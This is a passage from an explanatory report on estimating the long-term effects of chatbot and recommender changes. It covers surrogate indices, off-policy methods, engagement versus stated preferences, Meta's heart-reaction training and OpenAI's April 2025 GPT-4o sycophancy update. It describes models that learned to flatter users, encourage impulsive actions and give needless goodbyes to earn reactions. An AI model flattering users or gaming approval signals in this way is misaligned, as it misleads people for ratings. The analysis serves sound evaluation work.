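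### The record at Netflix and other platforms

The method has a better record than these examples might suggest. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed Netflix tests that compared 1,098 new versions of personalization algorithms with controls. They predicted each version's effect over 63 days from its first 14 days, using an autosurrogate index, which relies only on earlier values of the outcome itself. They then checked whether the predicted effects would have led to the same launch decisions as the measured 63-day effects, assuming Netflix launched every version with a significant positive effect.

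If Netflix had used the index to decide which versions to launch, 79% of its launches would have been versions with a significant positive effect over 63 days (the precision). It would have launched 65% of all versions with such an effect (the recall) and none with a significantly negative measured effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need to run 53% more tests at two weeks than at two months to achieve the same gains. Because shorter tests could let it run up to four times as many, they conclude that the speed probably outweighs the missed improvements.

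The paper also reports that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This figure is less informative because a rule that never found an effect would have agreed about 79% of the time, the share of versions with no significant effect over 63 days. The paper's other figures also imply slightly lower agreement, at most about 92.5%, because about 21% of versions had a significant effect over 63 days and 13.5% had one on the index.

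The comparison was also fairly easy because the outcome was an average over all 63 days, including the 14 days (22%) that the index used. An outcome measured only at the end, such as whether someone still subscribes, would be harder to predict.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who met for a day to compare experience. Their standard problem was to predict, from seven days of data, how a ranking change would affect daily active users after six months. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time. The paper cites Microsoft researchers who in 2012 could not find any experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other.

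Participants named three areas where reversals are more common: content quality and relevance, aggressive monetization in games, and some pricing experiments. The content quality examples are the most relevant to language models.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group, including those against clickbait and ad farms | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
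| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of a holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |

In each case, the early signal favored lower quality. A flattering chatbot is much more like these cases than like a typical change to an app's layout, so the low overall rate of reversals should not much reassure a developer who suspects flattery.

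Effects can also keep their sign but change greatly in size. The effect of Pinterest's notification badges on daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. Other effects grow. Participants estimated that ranking changes on social media reach half of their eventual effect on daily active users after about a month. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 15% of it is visible after a week, and detecting the effect at that point takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

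Participants agreed that it is often hard to improve on an autosurrogate. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same launch decision as the long-term outcome would, which is easier than estimating the size of an effect. They also preferred simple surrogates because teams tend to stop trusting an elaborate index when they can't explain why it moved. Autosurrogates do less well when the outcome has no obvious short-term version, when it is a rare event such as a travel booking, or when the product changes radically. Chatbot retention can lack an obvious short-term version. If people renew a subscription every 30 days, a two-week test may end before many have decided whether to stay.

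Every index needs some long experiments to validate it, although participants thought even a few could be very valuable. These experiments have to test the same kind of change the index will be used to evaluate, because an index that works for changes to notifications may be misleading for changes to ranking. Companies tend to end tests early when the effects are very large, especially when they are bad, so their long experiments include few large failures. This makes it easier to find evidence that an index can detect improvements than evidence that it can detect harm.

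All of this evidence comes from the platforms' own experience, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little of it is both systematic and public. They say chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they change a model or its instructions, but their examples come from recommenders, search engines, games and other online services.

### Learning from many weak experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can use them, instead of differences between people, to learn how short-term signals relate to long-term outcomes. Random assignment removes the effect of hidden causes such as free time. But if most experiments have small effects, fitting a line to each experiment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the signal gives a biased slope, however many experiments there are.

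To see why, let $s_k$ be the true effect of experiment $k$ on thumbs-up, and $\beta$ the effect of a point of thumbs-up on retention. The company only has estimates:

$$\hat s_k=s_k+e_k,\qquad \hat y_k=\beta s_k+u_k$$

The errors $e_k$ and $u_k$ come from chance differences between the people in each group. If the group with the new version happens to include more people with free time, both estimates will be too high. The errors are therefore related in the same way as thumbs-up and retention are across people. Call the slope of that relation $b$. With many experiments, the fitted line has the slope

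$$\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(s)+b\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

This is a weighted average of the causal slope and the misleading historical one. If $\beta=0.1$, $b=0.5$, and the errors have four times the variance of the true effects, the fitted slope is 0.42. Running more experiments only makes the estimate of 0.42 more precise, but running larger ones helps because it reduces the errors. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating the bias by randomly reshuffling who counts as having had the new version, so that every true effect is zero. The fitted line will still have a slope, 0.5 in this example.

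Experiment splitting removes the bias. Divide the people in each experiment at random into halves 1 and 2, estimate the effects separately in each half, and compute

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_k \hat s_{k,1}\,\hat y_{k,2}}{\sum_k \hat s_{k,1}\,\hat s_{k,2}}$$

The two halves have the same true effects but independent errors, so the errors cancel on average and the ratio approaches $\beta=0.1$ as the number of experiments grows. An ordinary regression of the second half's retention effects on the first half's thumbs-up effects would also avoid the related errors, but noise in $\hat s_{k,1}$ would inflate its denominator and flatten the slope to about 0.01. Bibaut and colleagues develop this method for several signals and more than two parts. With a linear model, the method needs only averages for each part of each experiment, so the company doesn't have to store every person's data.

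A company still needs at least as many long experiments as signals, and many companies have too few. The basic method also assumes that past experiments affected the outcome only through the measured signals. Bibaut and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing some signals to act as indicators of an unmeasured effect. But if none of the past experiments reduced people's trust in the model, even a perfect estimate of $\beta$ would not show that the new experiment will reduce it.

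In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash to check the assumptions behind the surrogate index. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relations were linear, treatment effects would follow the same trend over time as average outcomes. A statistical test rejected this shared trend ($p=2.3\times10^{-5}$). They therefore predict the long-term effect directly from short-term effects, using only past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path. In their tests, this method used data from days 6 to 19 to predict effects on day 55 and was more accurate than two index-style methods.

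Their theory assumes that each experiment is large enough to make sampling error negligible. If it isn't, some of the measured accuracy could come from chance differences between groups that last from day 19 to day 55. The matching could also fail for a model that flatters users. If its early effects look like those of a real improvement, the method will match it with real improvements and predict similar long-term effects.

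### Methods that allow for imperfect signals

Some methods use short-term signals without assuming that they capture the whole long-term effect. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) studies podcast recommendation at Spotify, where the goal was to find new shows that people would keep listening to over the next 60 days. Waiting 60 days for each result would make learning very slow, while optimizing for first-day listening could favor shows that don't keep their listeners.

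Their system starts with complete listening records for older shows and learns how each day's engagement relates to later days. For a new show, it uses the days observed so far to estimate average 60-day engagement and the uncertainty of that estimate. To choose a recommendation, it draws one plausible value for each show and picks the show with the highest draw, so shows with uncertain prospects still get some recommendations. As more days pass, observed engagement replaces prediction. The method did better in a live test than one without this gradual feedback, and Spotify now uses it in production.

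The system bases its uncertainty on how older shows behaved, so if a new show attracted people on the first day in some way that made them stop listening later, the early estimate could be wrong even though its uncertainty was low. The system would correct the estimate once it observed the later days, whereas an ordinary surrogate index never uses the new version's long-term outcome.

Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine surrogates with the off-policy methods that reweight logged data. They divide the expected long-term reward into a part that the signals predict and a part that depends on the action itself:

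$$q(x,y,s)=g(x,s)+h(x,y,s)$$

The surrogate index assumes that $h$ is zero. Saito and colleagues instead estimate it with a model $\hat h$, and use logged long-term rewards $r_i$ to compute

$$V_{\text{LOPE}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\frac{\pi(s_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(s_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat h(x_i,y_i,s_i)\big)+\hat h(x_i,\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\hat h(x_i,\pi)$ is the model's average prediction under the new policy. The formula looks like the doubly robust estimator, but its weight compares how often the two policies produce given short-term signals rather than how often they choose a given action. The estimate is right on average if the weights are accurate and either surrogacy holds or $\hat h$ correctly predicts the differences in long-term reward between actions that lead to the same signals.

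In the three-response example, suppose people give a thumbs-up to 70% of accurate responses, 50% of padded ones and 90% of flattering ones. For the heavily trained policy, a response with a thumbs-up gets a weight of 1.27 and one without gets 0.55, whereas ordinary reweighting gives each flattering response a weight of 24.5. But the smaller weights help only if $\hat h$ is good. If the true reward is a long-term outcome and $\hat h$ is zero, the estimate is 0.717 instead of the correct 0.504. To correct this, $\hat h$ has to capture that, among responses with a thumbs-up, a flattering one is worth 0.6 less than an accurate one, and the log has few flattering responses from which to learn this.

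Weights based on signals are also appealing for long text because they don't require multiplying over every token. But Saito and colleagues estimate them by averaging the ordinary action weights, which would bring that multiplication back. A developer who had already run a short experiment could instead estimate the weights by comparing the signals people gave to each policy, though Saito and colleagues didn't test this on language models.

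They tested their estimator on a music service where about four million people each got one of three recommendation policies for three weeks. They used first-week signals to predict streaming in the third week. The mean squared error was 8% to 13% lower than with the doubly robust estimator, and 10% to 16% lower than with a method that assumes surrogacy. Two weeks is short compared with the months over which trust might decline. The method still assumes comparability, which could fail if, for example, people's tastes change with the seasons.

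Outcomes months away are harder to predict, partly because they vary so much. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that Spotify successfully optimized part of its recommender for such outcomes. The paper also found that the most direct estimates of a recommendation's total long-term value had enormous standard errors.

### Training against the surrogate

The Netflix results come from versions that engineers proposed and tested, and the paper doesn't describe training any of them to maximize the index. A language model developer might train a model to do so, since an index that predicts retention is an attractive replacement for a reward model that predicts approval. The index would then be a learned reward, with the same risk of overoptimization as the reward model it replaced.

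One workshop participant described how a short-term signal can stop predicting a long-term outcome. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that increased engagement on day 7 also increased it on day 60. A team could then raise day 7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days. People would return because of the notification, not because they liked the product more, so engagement on day 7 would no longer predict engagement on day 60. Similarly, if a chatbot learned to ask for a thumbs-up, thumbs-up ratings would no longer predict retention.

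Yang and colleagues give another example of how a change can break comparability. Perhaps only a newspaper's most dedicated subscribers read a certain kind of article, so reading it predicts that someone will stay. If the newspaper persuades other subscribers to read it, the index will predict that they will stay too. Athey and colleagues show that a breakdown in comparability causes little bias when a change barely affects the signals, but training against the index pushes the signals as far as it can.

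An index that predicted well in past experiments can therefore predict poorly under optimization. Suppose that 98% of proposed changes are ordinary. Their effects on thumbs-up are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one point, and each point adds half a point of retention. The other 2% are flattering, and they add four points of thumbs-up but lower retention by one point. On randomly chosen changes, the index would predict the right sign 98% of the time. But a developer who tried 50 changes and launched the one with the highest index would launch a flattering one about 64% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 50 is flattering. On average, retention would fall by about 0.2 points. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 50 possibilities.

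Some evidence suggests that optimizing a surrogate can work when the choices are limited. In an experiment with about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, Yang and colleagues predicted long-term revenue from six months of revenue and reading data, then used the predictions to learn a policy for which subscribers should get a discount. They found that this policy did not perform significantly differently from one trained on the actual long-term outcome, and they ruled out large losses from using the surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had low statistical power. The policy also chose between only two options, a discount or none, which left little room for an action that raised predicted revenue without raising actual revenue.

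The index can be less accurate for choosing between two actions than for estimating an effect. Yang and colleagues prove that it leads to the best policy as long as the difference it predicts between the actions has the right sign for each kind of subscriber, even if the size is wrong. For a flattering model, the index fails even this weaker condition, since it predicts a difference of +2 when the true difference is −1.

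A developer who uses an index as a training target therefore needs long-term results from policies trained against it, not only from the experiments used to build the index. In the chatbot example, the developer would have to follow about 38,000 users for each version for the full six months to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point fall in retention.

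## Choosing an outcome that reflects what people want

A developer who follows enough users for six months can measure retention accurately, but people may keep using a product they wish they used less. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people can return to a service out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Off-policy estimates, residual tests and surrogate indices can't correct for this, because each one estimates whatever outcome the developer has chosen. If people wouldn't endorse that outcome, estimating it more precisely doesn't reduce the label error.

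### When people do what they don't want to do

A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may not want the host to refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model of online platforms around this example. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model treats the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants.

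A user views items one at a time. While the user still wants content, each item is worth $v$ on average. Viewing an item takes time that would be worth $W$ if spent elsewhere. After each item, the user still wants more with probability $q$. With probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.

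A session therefore has two phases. The person wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v-W$ from each. They then watch another $p/(1-p)$ items on impulse and lose $W$ on each. The expected utility $U$ and session length $T$ are

$$U=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective side decides whether to visit at all, and it stays away if $U$ would be negative.

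Suppose $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, so that people want five items per session.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the person stops visiting) | 0 |

If a company raises $p$ from 0 to 0.75, sessions grow by 60%, to eight items, while utility falls by 60%. If it instead keeps $p$ at 0 and makes the content interesting for longer, with $q=0.875$, sessions grow by the same amount, but utility rises to 8. An A/B test that measures session length gives the same result in both cases.

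Moreishness isn't always bad, because enjoyable content can appeal to both sides. If each 0.1 of moreishness also adds 0.08 to $v$, utility rises to a peak of 6 at $p=0.5$ and then falls to zero at about $p=0.90$, where sessions average 13.6 items. This is the same rise and fall as in overoptimization, even though the company measures engagement perfectly.

Engagement can also mislead when content isn't moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement would be similarly misleading for a chatbot that spread a simple answer over ten messages. But they prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Whether engagement is a good target therefore depends on the content's moreishness and value, which behavior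 during a session doesn't reveal.

One remedy is to ask people how much time they wanted to spend. At $p=0.75$, they would report wanting five items and watching eight. The three extra items equal $p/(1-p)$, so the company can use them to estimate $p$. But minimizing this excess would be a mistake, because someone who never visits has no unwanted use. In the case where utility peaks at $p=0.5$, people at the peak still watch one more item than they wanted.

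In this model, the decision to visit is better evidence of value than the length of the visit. This assumes that people anticipate how long they will stay and decide whether to visit on that basis, so it doesn't hold for someone who opens an app out of habit.

### Inferring value from behavior

Many kinds of behavior give some evidence of value, but it is hard to know how much weight to give each one. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) estimates these weights for Twitter notifications by using one explicit signal, the "See less often" button, as an anchor. It assumes that nobody clicks the button on a notification they value.

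A simplified example shows how an anchor works. Suppose people click the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value, whatever else they do with them. If they click it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then a tenth of those notifications are unwanted. Estimating the 2% requires further assumptions. Milli and colleagues assumed that people valued half of the notifications an algorithm chose and none of those sent at random, and compared what people did with each kind.

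How often people click "See less often" depends on what else they do. They often open a notification before deciding that they don't want more like it, so opened notifications get more of these clicks. A version of the model that ignored this gave an opened notification a 32% chance of being valued, below the 50% that the model assumed for all notifications. Allowing for it raised the figure to 65%. The full model gave 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link and 93% for replying.

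Milli and colleagues checked that this order was plausible, but they didn't compare the results with surveys or use them to rank live recommendations. The method also requires people to recognize what they don't want. Suppose chatbot users object to 2% of most kinds of bad answers but only 0.2% of flattering ones. The same calculation would imply that people value 90% of flattering answers, even if they would value none of them on reflection.

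### Asking people what they want to see

Surveys avoid some of these assumptions. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

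People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the chronological feed. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents, and it made people feel worse about those opponents. An average over all posts would not have shown the lower ratings for political ones.

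Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly 20 posts by what each person had said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side than the algorithm's feed did, but about as many on the other side. Stated preferences can therefore reinforce a bias that people hold on reflection. With only about 20 posts per person, the experiment can't show what such a ranking would select from a full platform.

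People's general values can differ from their behavior too. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify these values in posts. Users' own priorities had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The correlation with promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

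Replies may explain part of this. The values in posts that people liked or shared correlated with their own values at 0.22 to 0.41, but for posts they replied to, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to confront views they oppose, and that the algorithm then shows them more of those views. This casts doubt on the anchor model's figure of 93% for replies to notifications. But the data on personal behavior include only about 65 replies among 961 likes, shares and replies, and the study didn't test this explanation. A person who values kindness may also want to see a cruel post to answer it, so a mismatch in values doesn't prove that the post was unwanted.

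Platforms already use surveys in ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual items, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas most clicks and complaints come from a small minority.

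Few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. The prediction is itself a learned reward and can have large extrapolation errors. It can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts and reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

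The wording of the question also affects what a platform measures. Several participants got different answers when they asked whether people liked a post than when they asked whether it was "good for the world". Others found it hard to get ratings below 4 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish a good item from an excellent one. YouTube addressed this with a scale that ran from "not good" through three levels of praise to "absolutely outstanding". A chatbot developer who asks only whether an answer was satisfactory could miss a large decline in quality if the answers all still seem good enough.

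### Meta's model of heart reactions

Meta has tried training a chatbot on the hearts that users can attach to Meta AI's responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* and argue that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

Only about 0.1% of responses receive a heart, so Han and colleagues assembled a million examples in which 10% had one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict, from the conversation and the response, whether the user would add a heart. They call its prediction P[Love]. Given one response with a heart and one without, both from later conversations, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time.

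They then checked whether the model could forecast the results of live tests. They used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in heart reactions it had produced among users. The correlation was 0.95. With ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, and even the low end is a strong correlation.

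Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts. Han and colleagues next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot on a mixture of three rewards. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight for P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
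|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 19% for the 9.7% gain and 19% to 37% for the larger gain. Both intervals may be too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although many came from the same people.

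The trained chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often give one when a conversation ends well. The version with the highest weight began saying affectionate goodbyes to users who weren't leaving, and in one conversation it did so turn after turn while the user typed gibberish.

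The needless goodbyes could be an extrapolation error. A heart at the end of a good conversation may be a response to the whole conversation, and the reward model may wrongly attribute it to the goodbye. To test this, Meta would have to compare the hearts people gave to needless goodbyes with those they gave to ordinary replies in the same situations. Across all responses, however, the forecast still had the right direction after training, with P[Love] rising by 18% and 33% and live reactions by 9.7% and 28%.

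A model can predict hearts accurately even when hearts are the wrong outcome to optimize. In the three-response example, suppose people give a heart to 0.10% of accurate responses, 0.08% of padded ones and 0.20% of flattering ones. Training then raises the overall rate of hearts from 0.094% to 0.149%, while true value falls from 0.712 to 0.504. A model that predicted each rate exactly would still have a correlation of 1 with live reactions at every stage of training. The correlation of 0.95 is therefore evidence about extrapolation error in predicting hearts, for versions like the ten that Meta tested, but it does not show whether people who gave more hearts were better off.

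Other measures in the study suggest that some may not have been. Users reacted more warmly to a chatbot whose helpfulness score was 16% lower. This score comes from a model of annotators' preferences, so it is another learned reward, and the drop does not prove harm. But Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual from nonfactual responses. They recommend using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

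They argue that hearts are a sign of satisfaction, partly using data on retention. They recorded the feedback each person gave on their first day and checked whether that person was active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how many prompts the person had sent.

| Increase of 10 percentage points in first-day feedback | Odds ratio for retention |
|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
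| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

An odds ratio of 1.08 is the difference between a 50% and a 52% chance of staying. These figures compare different people, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

Even if the effect were causal, it would be tiny. Hearts follow about 0.1% of responses, so a 28% increase adds 0.028 percentage points, about 1/350 of the 10 points in the table. At the estimated rate, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%. Retention might still have improved for other reasons, but the odds ratios provide almost no basis for expecting that.

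### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar signal contributed to a public failure at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

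OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

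Before release, OpenAI's model generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some experts who tested it by hand felt that its behavior was slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the model because users responded positively.

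The rollout finished on April 25. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

By this account, the gap came mainly from label error, since the ratings themselves favored agreement. Delayed effects could have added to the harm, for example if someone acted on an impulsive plan that the model had encouraged and regretted it weeks later. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from the effects of memory and the other changes, so how much the new reward contributed is unknown.

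A larger A/B test or an off-policy estimate would only have measured the same approval. A direct test could have used prompts in which the user is wrong and counted how often the model agreed. If the old version agreed in 20% of cases and the new one in 35%, about 135 prompts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

OpenAI could also have turned its expert testers' impressions into a measurement by having them rate random responses from both versions on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which version wrote each one. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, OpenAI would have had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.08 in the average rating with 200 responses per version. The experts would have needed a question specifically about honesty or undue agreement, since they might have given higher general ratings to responses with a pleasant tone.

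OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing.

### Comparing candidate outcomes

Developers can use several outcomes that reflect people's interests more closely than a heart or a thumbs-up. Each one costs more or takes longer to measure, and training could distort any of them.

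| Outcome | Cost | Delay | How training could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Low if a program can check it | Minutes to months | Exploiting the check or neglecting whatever it leaves out |
| Later regret | Hundreds or thousands of survey answers | Days to weeks | Persuading people that they benefited |
| Choice after reflection | High, since people need time and information | Hours to days | Controlling the information they reflect on |
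| Well-being | Many thousands of survey answers | Weeks to months | Changing the standard by which people judge their lives |

Task success is often the best choice when a person has a clear goal, such as fixing a program or booking the right flight. The difficulty is defining the goal. In the homework example, checking the solution takes minutes, but if the student's aim is to pass the exam, success takes two months to measure.

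A developer can catch harms that people notice only later by asking users, a week after a conversation, whether they wish they had spent the time differently. This survey needs about 1,100 answers per version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in regret from 20% to 25%. The sample has to include people who have stopped using the chatbot, who may regret their conversations most and be least interested in answering. The survey also won't reveal bad advice that still seems good to the person who took it.

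Reflection can be as simple as asking people what they want to see in future, as in the 2023 Twitter experiment. It can also involve showing them a second opinion, facts they lacked or the consequences of each answer. Extra information helps most when learning something specific would change people's minds. If it comes from the same chatbot that gave the answers, the chatbot can mislead people twice, and raters it has already persuaded may stay persuaded.

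Well-being is closest to what many people care about, but changes to a single product have little effect on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting even a 0.05 effect with 80% probability takes about 6,300 answers per version. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change, using a six-month holdout for comparison, and found no difference in general well-being.

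Such results don't prove that platforms have no effect on well-being, because experiments on individual users miss changes in what other people post, and an average can hide a large effect on a small group.

Questions about specific experiences are more likely to detect a change than questions about general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being didn't change. A chatbot developer could similarly ask users whether the assistant agreed with something they later found to be wrong, or encouraged a decision they now regret, though each question would detect only the harm it describes.

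### The case for trusting users' choices

People usually know more about their own goals than a developer or annotator does. In Meta's experiment, the largest increases in hearts came from role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People may want a warmer tone in those conversations, and a developer who overrides that preference replaces their judgment with its own. A lower helpfulness score may reflect a standard that annotators developed for other tasks.

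Behavior on social media also gives some support to the idea that engagement reflects what people want. When Facebook and Instagram gave people largely chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The lost time may have been use people didn't want, as in the potato chip model, but they may also have found the chronological feeds less interesting. The Twitter users who rated individual posts slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall.

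Stated preferences are not a neutral standard for correcting behavior, because they depend on how the question is worded. Economists have traditionally trusted them less than behavior because they may not predict what people do. In the Twitter experiment, the feed that people chose still contained attacks on their opponents.

Participants in the platform workshop generally found that high-effort actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, were more valuable for long-term retention than quick reactions. Settings could be even better evidence of what people want, since people use them to decide what they will see later. But most platforms find that at most a few percent of users use their ranking controls, and the settings people end up with depend heavily on the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn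 the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

A person's choice is most trustworthy when they can judge the result themselves, have a real alternative, and would choose the same way after thinking about it. Someone who picks a shorter recipe over a longer one usually meets all three conditions. Someone who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for supporting their plan to quit a job may meet none of them, because the answer they are rating has also shaped their view of the plan.

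## Running the checks during training

After choosing an outcome and a way to estimate it, a developer will want to use the estimate throughout training to decide when to stop, which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to keep and what to try next. The sample sizes given so far assume that the estimate is made only once and doesn't influence any decisions. Repeated checks produce more false alarms, and using an estimate to select models makes that estimate less trustworthy.

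### Testing at every checkpoint

When nothing is wrong, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If a developer runs it at 20 checkpoints and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses 0.25%. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, so the correction works even if the tests share prompts or raters. However, each test becomes less sensitive, and the residual test needs about 890 labels instead of 465 for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 at a given checkpoint. The developer also has to fix the number of tests in advance. If the length of the run is unknown, test $k$ can instead use the level $0.05/(k(k+1))$, because these levels never add up to more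 than 5%.

A confidence sequence lets the developer look at the results after every label. It is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. For the mean residual after $n$ labels, one version extends on either side by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{n^2}\left(\log\frac{n+m}{m}+2\log\frac{1}{0.05}\right)}$$

This holds if the residuals are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, or if they always lie within a range of width $2\sigma$. The developer chooses the constant $m$ in advance, and the interval is most efficient at about $8m$ labels. With $m=25$, that is 200 labels, at which point the interval is 55% wider than an ordinary one. In return, the developer can stop labeling as soon as the interval excludes zero. For the heavily trained policy in the three-response example, that would typically take about 20 labels. If the labels come from successive checkpoints,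 the interval covers the average gap so far, which lags behind the current gap when the gap is growing.

A simpler rule is to stop when a held-out score falls twice in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on simulated training curves, 60% of which peaked and then declined. The rule caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in training loss caught only 38% of the declining runs.

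The false-alarm rate is low because the healthy runs that Zhang and colleagues simulated kept improving to the end. Once a run has leveled off, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order through noise alone. The rule would then stop the run about 52% of the time over six evaluations and 97% of the time over 20. Runs do level off, as in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, so a stopping rule should also consider the size of the decline relative to its standard error.

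### Picking the best checkpoint

Suppose a developer rates 100 responses from each of 20 equally good checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint with the highest average rating. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the winner's average rating will be about 0.056 too high. If the checkpoints' true values instead vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real.

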